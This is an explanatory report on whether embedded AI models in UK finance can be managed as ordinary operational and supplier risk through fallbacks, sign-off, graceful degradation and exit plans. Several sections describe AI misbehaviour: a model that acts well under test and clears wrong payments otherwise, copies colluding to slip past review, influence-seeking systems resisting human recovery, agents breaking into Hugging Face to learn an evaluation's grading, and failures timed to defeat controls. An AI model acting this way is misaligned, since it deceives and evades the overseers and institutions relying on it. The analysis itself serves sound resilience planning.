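# Treating AI model failure as operational risk: fallbacks, human sign-off, graceful degradation and exit plans

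## What operational risk and business continuity mean for an embedded AI model

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Business continuity is the planning that keeps a service running, or restores it in time, after something it depends on fails. Large organisations have long applied both ideas to their data centres, phone lines and contractors, and now have to decide how well the ideas fit embedded models. An embedded model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model built into an organisation's working processes, usually supplied by another company. Some embedded models are also agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text.

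Some people argue that an embedded AI model is no riskier than any other supplier. It will sometimes fail, and an organisation with a fallback, human sign-off, graceful degradation and an exit plan can absorb the failure. Critics reply that a model can fail in ways those controls weren't designed to catch. The same fault may disable the backup, or the failure may bypass the people meant to stop it.

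### How far UK finance has embedded AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) shows how much British financial firms already rely on AI models. It presents the fourth survey that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Outside suppliers account for 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material, which roughly means those with the largest impact. That last share was 35% two years earlier, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

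The 53% figure largely reflects what a few big institutions do, because ten firms account for 62% of the highly material systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also warns against reading the survey results as a description of the whole sector, since most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and both the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024. Highly material systems are only about 7% of all reported systems, so those from outside suppliers make up a little under 4% of the total (53% of 7%).

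The technology has also changed. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, makes up 56% of reported systems. The nearest earlier figure is from Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), where foundation models, the large general-purpose models that generative AI usually runs on, made up 17% of use cases. The two measures do not match exactly, but that probably does not explain the whole gap.

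Firms have been more cautious about letting models act. About 80% have deployed agents, but most of these agents only make recommendations, while people decide and execute. Only 2% of firms report agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% use or plan to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. Where they lack that knowledge, they rely on contracts and the supplier's assurances. The three largest companies selling access to models account for 54% of reported provider relationships. Firms described many of their cloud-computing relationships as critical and hard to replace, but Lewis Silkin notes that only a minority had tested exit plans.

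### What counts as operational risk

The standard definition of operational risk comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for banks. Its *Definitions and application*, in force since January 2023, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. This includes legal risk, such as a regulator's fine for missed money laundering. It excludes strategic and reputational risk, such as the loss of customers who no longer trust the bank's software.

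The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, a companion chapter, sorts operational losses into seven event types. The last column of the table below adds an example of how an embedded model could be involved.

| Event type | What it covers | With an embedded model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts meant to defraud, steal or get round rules, involving at least one insider | An employee uses the model to hide transfers |
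| External fraud | Theft, forgery or hacking by a third party | An attacker feeds the model misleading input |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, safety or discrimination law | A hiring model rejects applicants unlawfully |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintended or negligent failures towards clients; flawed products | The model gives customers unsuitable advice |
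| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, vandalism, terrorism | Fire destroys the machines that run the model |
| Business disruption and system failures | Hardware, software, telecoms and utility failures | The supplier's service goes down |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing; trouble with counterparties and vendors | Staff connect the model to the wrong data |

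The Basel Committee's examples of operational risk already include "model errors", "model / system misoperation" and outsourcing, so AI suppliers need no new category. When an outside company runs an activity, a bank must count the resulting losses it is responsible for, but not those the outside company pays itself.

Two of the seven types are fraud, so operational risk already covers deliberate harm, such as embezzlement and hacking, as well as accidents. But both fraud definitions require a person or firm behind the act, either an "internal party" or a third party. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, fits neither definition well. It is not an employee, but if it handles the bank's payments all day, it is not clearly an outsider either. A bank might well record the resulting loss as system misoperation, alongside data-entry mistakes. That choice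 would matter less for the accounts than for the controls, because the usual defences against fraud (separated duties, surprise checks) differ from the defences against typing errors.

The Basel rules also rely on past losses. Larger banks generally multiply their average annual operational losses over ten years by 15 to get one input to their capital calculation. They record the date an event began separately from the date they discovered it, since they can discover it long afterward. Firms that embedded generative models in the last two or three years have no ten-year record for those models.

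### How continuity planning works

Continuity planning starts from the premise that the bad event happens anyway. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint policy with the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's arm for supervising banks and insurers, assumes that disruptions will occur and will stop firms from operating as usual for a time. In outline, a firm then does four things:

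1. It identifies its important business services. These are services to people outside the firm whose disruption could cause clients intolerable harm, or threaten the firm itself or the financial system. Payroll does not qualify, although it may help to deliver a service that does.
2. It maps what each service depends on. Mazars' *Operational resilience*, an accountancy firm's guide, lists people, processes, technology, facilities and information, and adds that firms should consider where they lack a substitute.
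3. It sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption to the service that it has decided it can accept.
4. It rehearses the loss under "severe but plausible" scenarios, and repairs whatever would push it past the tolerance.

Firms plan for the continuity of a whole service, and the computer system is only one thing the service needs. For a bank, customers' payments are the important service, and the model that screens them for fraud is one part of that service.

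An impact tolerance must include a length of time or a deadline, such as the end of the day. Where it makes sense, firms must combine this with another measure. The Bank of England suggests a level of customer complaints or a volume of interrupted transactions. The Basel Committee has a similar concept, a "tolerance for disruption". Protiviti's *Supervisory authorities and Basel Committee* quotes it as covering disruption "from any type of operational risk", wording that includes fraud as well as power cuts.

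### A bank's payment monitoring, and four controls

An example makes the controls easier to test. All its figures are assumed.

A bank's payment monitoring raises 20,000 alerts a day, each on a payment that looks unusual. An embedded model reads every alert, clears 19,000 as harmless and passes 1,000 to a team of 60 analysts. Each analyst can handle 50 alerts a day, so the team can handle 3,000 and normally uses a third of its capacity. Without the model, the bank would need 400 analysts to keep up, and its 60 would fall another 17,000 alerts behind every day. Some 2,500 of the daily alerts concern high-value payments, and the bank's impact tolerance requires all of these to be checked by the end of the day.

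A *fallback* is another way of doing a model's work when the model fails, such as a second model, fixed rules or staff. The bank might keep a second supplier's model ready to take over the sorting. In October 2026 the FCA said it expects firms to maintain fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model, as reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

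*Human sign-off* is a rule that a person must approve the model's output or action before it takes effect. In the example, an analyst decides each of the 1,000 alerts the model passes on. The model's 19,000 clearances take effect without review, so sign-off covers one alert in twenty unless the bank extends it.

*Graceful degradation* is a planned step down to a reduced but safe level of service. If the model stops, the analysts can check all 2,500 high-value alerts and 500 others by hand. The remaining 17,000 wait or go through cruder rules. Whether that is safe depends on how serious those remaining alerts are.

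An *exit plan* is a prepared way to stop using a supplier and move the work elsewhere. The bank would need contract terms that allow it to leave, its own copy of past alerts and decisions, and a replacement it has tried out. Leaving may become harder. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records some participants' concern about switching suppliers once models sit inside agents throughout a firm's core processes.

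### Five kinds of failure

In an *outage*, the model stops answering. Alerts pile up on the analysts' screens and everybody knows within minutes. Most continuity planning is designed for this kind of event.

A *silent failure* is one in which the system keeps answering normally while its answers are wrong. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a lender whose credit-scoring model is applied to a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and all availability measures look normal, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new customers. Because the system never goes down, the lender never breaches a tolerance set in hours of downtime. Shelby wants firms to monitor the model's inputs and the accuracy of its outputs, and to fix in advance the level of error at which they will treat the service as having failed. The argument rests on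 an illustration rather than measured incidents, but it is hard to dispute, because checking that a system responds doesn't show whether the response is right. The Bank of England suggests also measuring complaints and interrupted transactions, but this helps only partly, since a money launderer whose payment goes through, for example, has no reason to complain.

A *common-cause failure* happens when a single cause makes several systems fail together, without anyone intending it. For example, a power cut could stop both the bank's main model and its backup if they run in the same data centre. Shelby sees the same danger across the whole sector, because firms that build on the same handful of models share a dependency that no single firm can see or remove on its own. UK law partly addresses this by letting the Treasury place a supplier under direct oversight as a critical third party.

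In a *coordinated failure*, several copies of a model act together towards a harmful result, either by communicating or by responding alike to the same cue. Suppose one copy sorts the bank's alerts and a second reviews a sample of its work. If both treat the same feature of a payment as a reason to let it through, the second copy will find nothing wrong with payments it should stop, even if the two never communicate.

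In an *adversarial failure*, an attacker or a model with its own aims is pursuing a particular result and can adapt to the controls. A criminal gang that learns the bank checks only high-value alerts during an outage can split its transfers into smaller ones and wait for the next outage. A model with its own aims could perform well whenever the bank tests it and clear the wrong payments the rest of the time.

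These labels overlap because "silent" describes whether the bank can see a failure, while "common-cause", "coordinated" and "adversarial" describe its cause. A single failure may well be both silent and adversarial.

### The chance that the control fails too

A simple formula ties the controls to money:

**yearly loss = failures per year × c × loss per uncontrolled failure**

Here *c* is the chance that the controls fail, given that the model has failed. Suppose the bank's model fails twice a year, the controls miss one failure in twenty (*c* = 0.05), and each missed failure costs £10m. The expected loss is 2 × 0.05 × £10m, or £1m a year. Without working controls, *c* would be 1 and the expected loss would be £20m a year. These figures are again assumed, and the formula is crude because it assumes every missed failure costs the same.

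The £1m is an average. The bank would lose nothing in most years and £10m about once a decade. Over ten years it would have about 20 model failures, and if the controls' misses are independent, the chance that the controls catch all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A clean ten-year record, the length of history that the Basel rules ask for, would thus be quite likely even if the estimate of *c* were exactly right. It would be even weaker evidence about kinds of failure that had not yet occurred.

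The value of *c* may also differ between kinds of failure. Suppose nine failures in ten are ordinary outages, for which 0.05 is correct, and the tenth is a kind that the controls never stop. The overall *c* is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.145, and the expected loss rises to £2.9m a year, even though the model fails no more often and each uncontrolled failure costs the same.

A bank can estimate *c* for outages by switching the model off and observing the result. That estimate applies to other failures only if whatever causes them doesn't also affect the controls. The dispute about embedded models is mostly about whether this condition holds, and what happens to *c*, when failures are shared, coordinated or deliberate as well as random.

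## The case that an AI model is one more supplier

The argument for treating an embedded model like any other supplier has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any supplier can fail.
2. Continuity planning limits the effect of a failure, whatever caused it. (The dispute turns on this premise.)
3. A model's failure has the same effects as other failures: it gives no output, or it gives wrong output.
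4. Therefore the controls that firms use for other suppliers are enough for a model.

Few people would deny that suppliers fail. The claim that a model's failures have familiar effects is also fairly safe, if "output" includes an agent's actions, such as a payment to the wrong account. The remaining claim, that causes don't matter, is more open to dispute.

A good practical reason to treat an AI model as one more supplier is that a firm can plan for losing it, whatever the cause. No firm can list everything that might put a data centre out of action, but fire, flood and a strike all leave the firm without the building, and a second site helps with all of them. Planning for the effect takes less work than planning for each cause, and it also covers causes that nobody thought of. If the model at the bank in the running example stops, the analysts turn to the high-value alerts, whether a cable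 broke or the supplier went bankrupt.

Read strictly, the premise means that *c* in the earlier formula, the chance that the controls fail too, is the same for every cause. But the supplier argument only requires *c* to be low enough, for every kind of failure, that the firm can bear the loss.

Shelby similarly calls the tools of operational resilience "indifferent" to whether a service depends on an AI model, a database or a payment network. A firm using them asks only what happens to the service if it loses that component. But the disputed premise is about why the component fails, which can affect how well a fallback works. A second site can replace a building lost to fire or flood, but it is less useful against an arsonist who knows both addresses.

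### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the outlook behind the supplier argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and think people can keep it under control without technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies. They write about society as a whole and don't set out the four steps above, but they defend something close to the disputed premise, because they expect defences built against human attackers to work against misaligned models too.

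"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements removed the doubt. It treats nuclear war differently because more observation would do little to settle whether one will happen.

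Their doubts rest mainly on how organisations adopt technology. A firm lets a system make important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws because its owner asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with more important decisions.

This is convincing for a model that misbehaves openly, but less so for one that behaves well until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an important engineering problem in which defenders have advantages. Defenders can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on defences outside the model, including existing financial controls.

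Several of the recommended controls come from ordinary engineering. Under *least privilege*, a system gets only the access its task requires. A *circuit breaker* stops operations automatically when some measure passes a safety threshold. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in prices in which automated trading probably played a part. A *fail-safe* puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state by default.

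The bank could use all three. It could let the model clear alerts but not create payments or edit customer records. If the model gave no answer on a high-value alert, the bank would hold the payment. If the model cleared more than, say, 19,500 alerts in a day, against its usual 19,000, automatic clearing would stop. None of these rules depends on why the model failed, which is why they suit the supplier argument. But they only catch behaviour that breaches a limit the bank has set. A model that wrongly cleared 50 payments and passed 50 harmless ones to the analysts instead would still have cleared its usual 19,000.

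Narayanan and Kapoor have much less faith in human sign-off on every decision. They expect reviewers to start approving decisions without properly checking them, or the firm to lose out to competitors with looser checks. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that calls people in when needed, and reversible actions. They also concede that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them. They compare this with the worms, or self-spreading malicious programs, that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. So they would accept the four controls only with qualifications.

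Other writers share this outlook. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. Its two writers specialize in environmental controversies and disclaim any expert knowledge of AI. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* advises managers to apply "proven governance, integration and risk strategies". Neither piece offers evidence about how well those strategies work on a model that misbehaves.

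### Two replies to critics in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor defended their position twice in 2026, first in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government limits on what companies may release. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May, argues instead for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They think limits on release would delay the dangers by a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones.

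Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is again the internet worm. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Yet governments did not restrict access to computers. Software makers fixed flaws sooner, tested more of their code automatically, and paid outsiders who reported problems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and expect the same with AI, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences. But the precedent concerns people who misuse technology, so it is less useful to a firm whose own model fails.

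By September, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, had reported incidents in which their agents escaped control. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), which argues that known methods of AI control, which place restrictions around a model rather than change the model itself, would have prevented the break-in, and that OpenAI had not used them.

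That partly supports the supplier argument, because if familiar precautions would have worked, the incident looks like a failed process, which operational risk covers. But they also write that AI control is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in better methods. They concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. More reassuringly, they note that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and that the behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

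Their position in September is thus more conditional than the supplier argument's conclusion. The controls are enough if somebody applies them and keeps improving them. A bank that buys its model depends on the supplier for part of that work, and most firms in the Bank of England's survey lacked deep knowledge of such systems.

### Why UK regulators rely on existing rules

British regulators have reached a similar position for more practical reasons. Shelby reports that the FCA has repeatedly said it will not write rules specifically for AI, because detailed rules are a poor fit for a technology that changes within months. It relies instead on general duties that apply whatever technology a firm uses, including the Consumer Duty on outcomes for retail customers, the regime that makes named senior managers accountable, and the operational resilience rules described earlier.

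The Bank of England takes the same view. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had accused it of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in her letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), and gave several reasons for keeping the existing framework. She argues that rules that specify outcomes can cope with rapid change. She also notes that when the Bank and the FCA consulted firms in 2022, many replied that the rules posed no barrier to adopting AI safely, and that the Bank's 2023 principles on model risk, though written for any technology, deliberately include factors that matter for AI.

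Breeden does not claim that these rules will always be enough. She writes that financial firms do not yet seem to use more advanced AI in ways that threaten the whole system, but that the risk is likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such threats, has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate whether trading agents might move together and worsen a market shock, and it has left open whether AI needs "further action or guardrails".

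As of Breeden's letter, the Treasury had not yet designated any critical third parties under the framework, and its officials were still gathering evidence. The Treasury Committee wanted the large AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026.

The regulators' choice of a rule that covers every technology gives the supplier argument less support than it may appear to. The rule requires the bank to keep payments within their impact tolerance, but it doesn't guarantee that the bank's fallback will achieve that, so someone could easily support the rule while doubting the fallback.

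### Shelby's matrix and the bank's monitoring

Shelby offers a method for finding out which models a firm could do without. He believes AI models fail in some unusual ways, including silently, but he wants firms to deal with this by extending their existing resilience work, without setting up a separate system for AI risk. His main tool is what he calls the criticality-substitutability matrix.

A firm first lists every AI model that each important service depends on, including models inside products it has bought. It then classifies each model by criticality and substitutability. *Criticality* is how much the model contributes to the service and how much harm its failure would cause. *Substitutability* is how easily the firm could keep the service going without the model, and it has three grades. A model is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable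 time and effort. It is *degradable* if the service could fall back on staff, fixed rules or some other reduced method and stay within its impact tolerance. It is *irreducible* if no workable fallback exists. Combining criticality and substitutability gives four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Obtain assurance from the supplier, plan for exit, tell the board, and work to make the model replaceable |
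| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the model, and rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor the model, and stop it from creeping into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Staff count as a fallback only if the firm still employs enough of them, they can do the work without the model, and they practise often enough to stay good at it. If a firm has let its manual process lapse, it cannot do without the model, even if its records list a manual fallback.

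His examples include a transaction-monitoring model that replaced a set of fixed rules. If the firm has scrapped the rules and has no other fallback, the model belongs in Tier 1. Monitoring is also highly critical at the bank in this report's example, but the bank's 60 analysts can check every high-value alert by hand, as the tolerance requires. The model is therefore degradable and belongs in Tier 2.

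The bank could lose that place without changing the model. On a normal day the analysts handle 1,000 alerts, which takes 20 people. In an outage, checking the 2,500 high-value alerts takes 50. So on most days the bank pays 30 people largely in case the model fails, and another ten to cover sickness and holidays. A manager looking for savings would soon notice them. If the bank cut the team to 20, normal service would continue, but in an outage 1,500 high-value alerts would still be waiting at the end of the day. The model would then belong in Tier 1, though perhaps nobody would have updated the register.

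The bank's tier also depends on how it worded its tolerance. If the tolerance covered all 20,000 alerts, the bank would need 400 analysts and would be in Tier 1 today with the same model. Tier 2 therefore means only that the bank can meet the tolerance it chose.

Classifying models one at a time can also hide a shared dependency, so Shelby adds a check on each provider. A bank might use one company's model for monitoring, customer service and document checks, and lose all three if that provider fails. Shelby acknowledges that the matrix is qualitative, and he demonstrates it only on invented cases, so it hasn't been shown to predict which firms cope with a failure. The matrix also has no axis for cause, so it puts the bank's monitoring in the same tier whether the failure is an accident or an attack. That makes sense only if the fallback works equally well against both.

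### Fraud and insiders

Operational risk includes fraud, so supporters of the supplier argument can fairly point out that banks already plan for people who want to cause a loss. A large bank employs thousands of people, a few of whom will steal if they can. Without knowing who they are, the bank limits each person's access, divides sensitive tasks between employees and checks the accounts afterwards. It could treat a model as one more employee of unknown character, without settling whether the model has aims of its own.

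This is a strong argument against the view that deliberate harm puts AI models outside operational risk altogether. It gives weaker support to the premise that causes don't matter. Banks need fraud departments because the remedy for a loss depends partly on its cause.

So "the same controls" has to mean everything firms already do about operational risk, including their defences against dishonest staff. The argument is more plausible when read this way, but it also means the bank needs more than fallbacks, human sign-off, graceful degradation and an exit plan.

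### Two failures that firms survived

Ordinary suppliers have also failed everywhere at once, and attackers have used them to reach their customers. The two best-known cases are a good test because both disabled large organisations, which later recovered.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting normally. Microsoft estimated that the update had hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all those running Windows, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Six days later CrowdStrike announced that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again. Delta Air Lines needed about five days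 to restore its schedule, cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500m.

Recovery was possible because engineers found the cause within hours, the customers' data was intact, and removing one faulty file repaired every machine. Technicians needed time, access to the machines and, for encrypted ones, the right recovery keys.

In June 2017 malicious software known as NotPetya hit Maersk, the Danish shipping group. Attackers had spread it by tampering with updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it destroyed data on computers far beyond Ukraine. The British and American governments later identified the attackers as the Russian military. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10bn. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications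 in ten days. Staff meanwhile kept ships and containers moving using manual processes, and volumes fell by only about 20%. Maersk put its own cost at $250m to $300m.

Maersk also needed luck to recover. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the company had backups of most individual servers but none of its domain controllers, the machines that control who can use which parts of the network. Its approximately 150 domain controllers held copies of one another's data, and nobody had planned for losing them all at once. NotPetya wiped every one it could reach. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network.

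These cases support the supplier argument, because planning, manual work and spare capacity got organisations through failures that hit thousands of firms and, with NotPetya, were deliberate. But recovering is a lower standard than staying within an impact tolerance. The bank has promised to check its high-value alerts by the end of each day, so a six- or ten-day recovery would help it only if its analysts could check those alerts in the meantime. The Maersk case also shows that 150 backups can give no more protection than one when the same event can reach them all.

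Both failures were easy to notice because the screens went dark, and neither adapted to the recovery effort. The faulty CrowdStrike file behaved the same way on the last machine as on the first. NotPetya's makers intended harm, but the software followed a fixed course once released, and there is no public sign that they tried to obstruct Maersk's engineers during the ten days of rebuilding.

Ransomware gangs are a closer comparison. They often find and disable a victim's backups before demanding money, and many firms have recovered from them too. To recover, a firm has to find the intruder and shut it out before trusting any restored system or data. If the bank's own model were the source of the harm, the bank would first have to suspect a system that was still answering every alert on time.

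## The case that coordinated or deliberate failure is different

Critics of the supplier argument dispute its premise that continuity planning limits the effect of a failure whatever caused it. They raise two independent objections. The *shared-model objection* is that organisations using the same model will fail together, even if nobody intends harm, and that any plans relying on help from the rest of the market will fail too. The *directed-failure objection* is that a model, or a person steering it, may be trying to bring about a particular result, and may act when the controls are weakest.

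### When every firm's plan needs the same help

Insurers call the shared-model problem accumulation. An insurer can cover a thousand houses in different towns because they seldom burn on the same day, but if the houses are all on one flood plain, a single flood could force it to pay for all of them at once. Central bankers similarly worry that a plan that would work for any one bank may not work for all banks together.

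Suppose the bank in the running example has a contract with a staffing agency for 200 extra analysts whenever its model stops, enough to check 10,000 of the 17,000 alerts that its own team cannot reach. Nine other banks use the same model and have the same contract, but the agency has only 250 analysts. If one bank loses its connection to the model, the agency can send the full 200. If the model fails, all ten banks will ask for a total of 2,000 analysts and get 25 each, enough for 1,250 alerts per bank. No bank made a mistake in its own plan, and none could have found the problem by rehearsing alone.

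Trouble at one bank can also spread through the way others respond. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, modelled a cyber attack on the network that American banks use for large payments. They estimate that disabling any one of the five busiest banks would disrupt an average of 31% of the network. If other banks then held on to their cash, the payments they failed to make could exceed two and a half times a day's GDP. Holding on to cash is sensible for one bank but harmful when all of them do it. The same mechanism applies to failures of AI models, although the study covers only payments.

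The shared-model objection shows that firms cannot judge their continuity plans one at a time, not that planning is useless. A supporter of the supplier argument could accept this and ask regulators to run market-wide rehearsals. How much a second supplier's model would help depends on how often the two models go wrong together, which researchers can measure.

### Christiano's argument about recovery

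The directed-failure objection has an influential early version in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that disaster would come from a single machine suddenly seizing power. He describes two more gradual routes. In one, AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported crime, at the expense of what people actually want. The other route concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, and it bears directly on recovery plans. The argument goes roughly as follows:

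1. Training tries out a great many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
2. A system that wanted influence would score well too, because good performance is how it would gain influence.
3. Tests may not separate such a system from an honest one. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence.
4. Society comes to depend on automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together.
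5. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave, because they stand to gain more from what follows a breakdown than from cooperating with existing institutions.

Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a period of "heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. In his scenario, a few systems respond badly to the shock and make it worse. More systems then fail because conditions no longer resemble their training, and frightened people also fail. The systems could fail together without communicating, because they would all be facing the same crisis.

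Continuity planners usually study failures such as fires, which are no more likely to happen when the second site is closed for repairs. In Christiano's account, by contrast, losing the ability to recover sets off the failure. He also thinks a good record with small failures could mislead people. If they fix every small fault promptly, they may never have the medium-sized failure that would have warned them about a large one.

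Recovery would also be harder. The cause of an ordinary accident is usually gone afterwards, but here the influence-seeking systems would remain, and people might be unable to get rid of them. In a later podcast interview (Filan and Christiano, 2021), Christiano said that once people had delegated nearly all their work to AI systems, they would have no other way to get it done, and the systems could stop them from taking it back.

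Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce a system that seeks influence, and this is the weakest part of the argument. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. The essay contains no experiments, and it predates the models that firms now embed.

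The argument also makes continuity planning more useful than critics tend to notice. If such systems behave well for as long as people could manage without them, a working fallback would prevent the failure as well as limit the damage. Christiano thinks people could hardly withstand such a failure without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on machines. That is an argument for better fallbacks, though a bank on its own could do little about society's dependence.

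### Why probabilities mislead against an adversary

The same concern with timing appears in work on terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security had promoted:

**risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does**

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the bank's yearly loss, with the chance of success in place of *c*. Brown and Cox object to using such formulas for attacks, though not for earthquakes or machine faults. They argue that attackers gather information before they act, so the terms of the formula depend on what the attackers learn and decide.

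An attacker might strike only on days when the chance of success is at least *p*. A more patient attacker sets *p* closer to 1, waiting longer but failing less often. The defender can't work out the chance of success without knowing how patient the attacker is, and the formula doesn't include patience.

An estimate may also change what it is meant to measure. Suppose attackers know how experts have ranked five possible attacks. They avoid the top two, where they expect strong defences, and the bottom two, which seem too hard. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. If unsure attackers instead copy the experts' first choice, any ranking will come true, even a random one.

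Past losses can mislead as well. In an invented example, Brown and Cox give the following record of successful attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A, but both groups of attackers succeed more often with B. A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A bank's loss records have a similar weakness. Ten years of data show where past failures occurred, but they may be a poor guide to the next one if somebody is choosing where it occurs.

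Keeping the estimates secret would not solve the problem, because the attacker may still learn more than the defender. In another example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and success would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. Light protection against both is better if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work and will switch to A if it wouldn't. It then saves 576,000 lives on average, because it also helps when the attacker switches, while the obvious choice, heavy protection against B, saves 540,000 (60% of 900,000).

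To address this, intelligence analysts could allow for what the attackers know. In a reply to a critic, Brown and Cox argue that this may be worse than useless when attackers know things the analysts do not.

These examples show that probability estimates can mislead, but not how often they do. Brown and Cox still want defenders to plan, by listing the different things an attacker might know and choosing the plan whose worst expected result is least bad. They would also put less effort into guessing where attacks will come and more into resilience, which helps against attacks, accidents and natural disasters. Their position is close to the supplier argument, except that they would design the fallback for the worst day an adversary could choose.

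### A failure timed for the bank's worst days

The bank's figures show how much the choice of day could matter. The bank needs 50 of its 60 analysts at work to check all 2,500 high-value alerts by hand. Suppose holidays and sickness leave it with fewer than 50 on 5 days in every 100. If the model stops on one of those days, the bank will miss its tolerance.

A random failure has a 5% chance of falling on a thin day, so *c* = 0.05 and the expected loss is £1m a year, as before. If the model or an attacker times both of the year's failures for thin days, *c* = 1 and the loss rises to £20m a year. The bank would still pass a drill on 95 days out of 100.

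Timing needn't be perfect to do harm. Suppose all the thin days fall within the 20 days in 100 that anyone could pick out from a calendar of school holidays and long weekends. A failure on a random one of those 20 days has a one-in-four chance of hitting a thin day. That gives *c* = 0.25 and an expected loss of £5m a year.

Whether failures can be timed also affects which improvements are worth paying for. If the bank hires enough people to cut its thin days from 5 in 100 to 2, the expected loss from random failures drops from £1m to £0.4m. The loss from perfectly timed failures stays at £20m, because the bank still has about seven thin days a year and two are enough to cause that loss. To reduce it, the bank would have to eliminate almost all its thin days or make them hard to predict.

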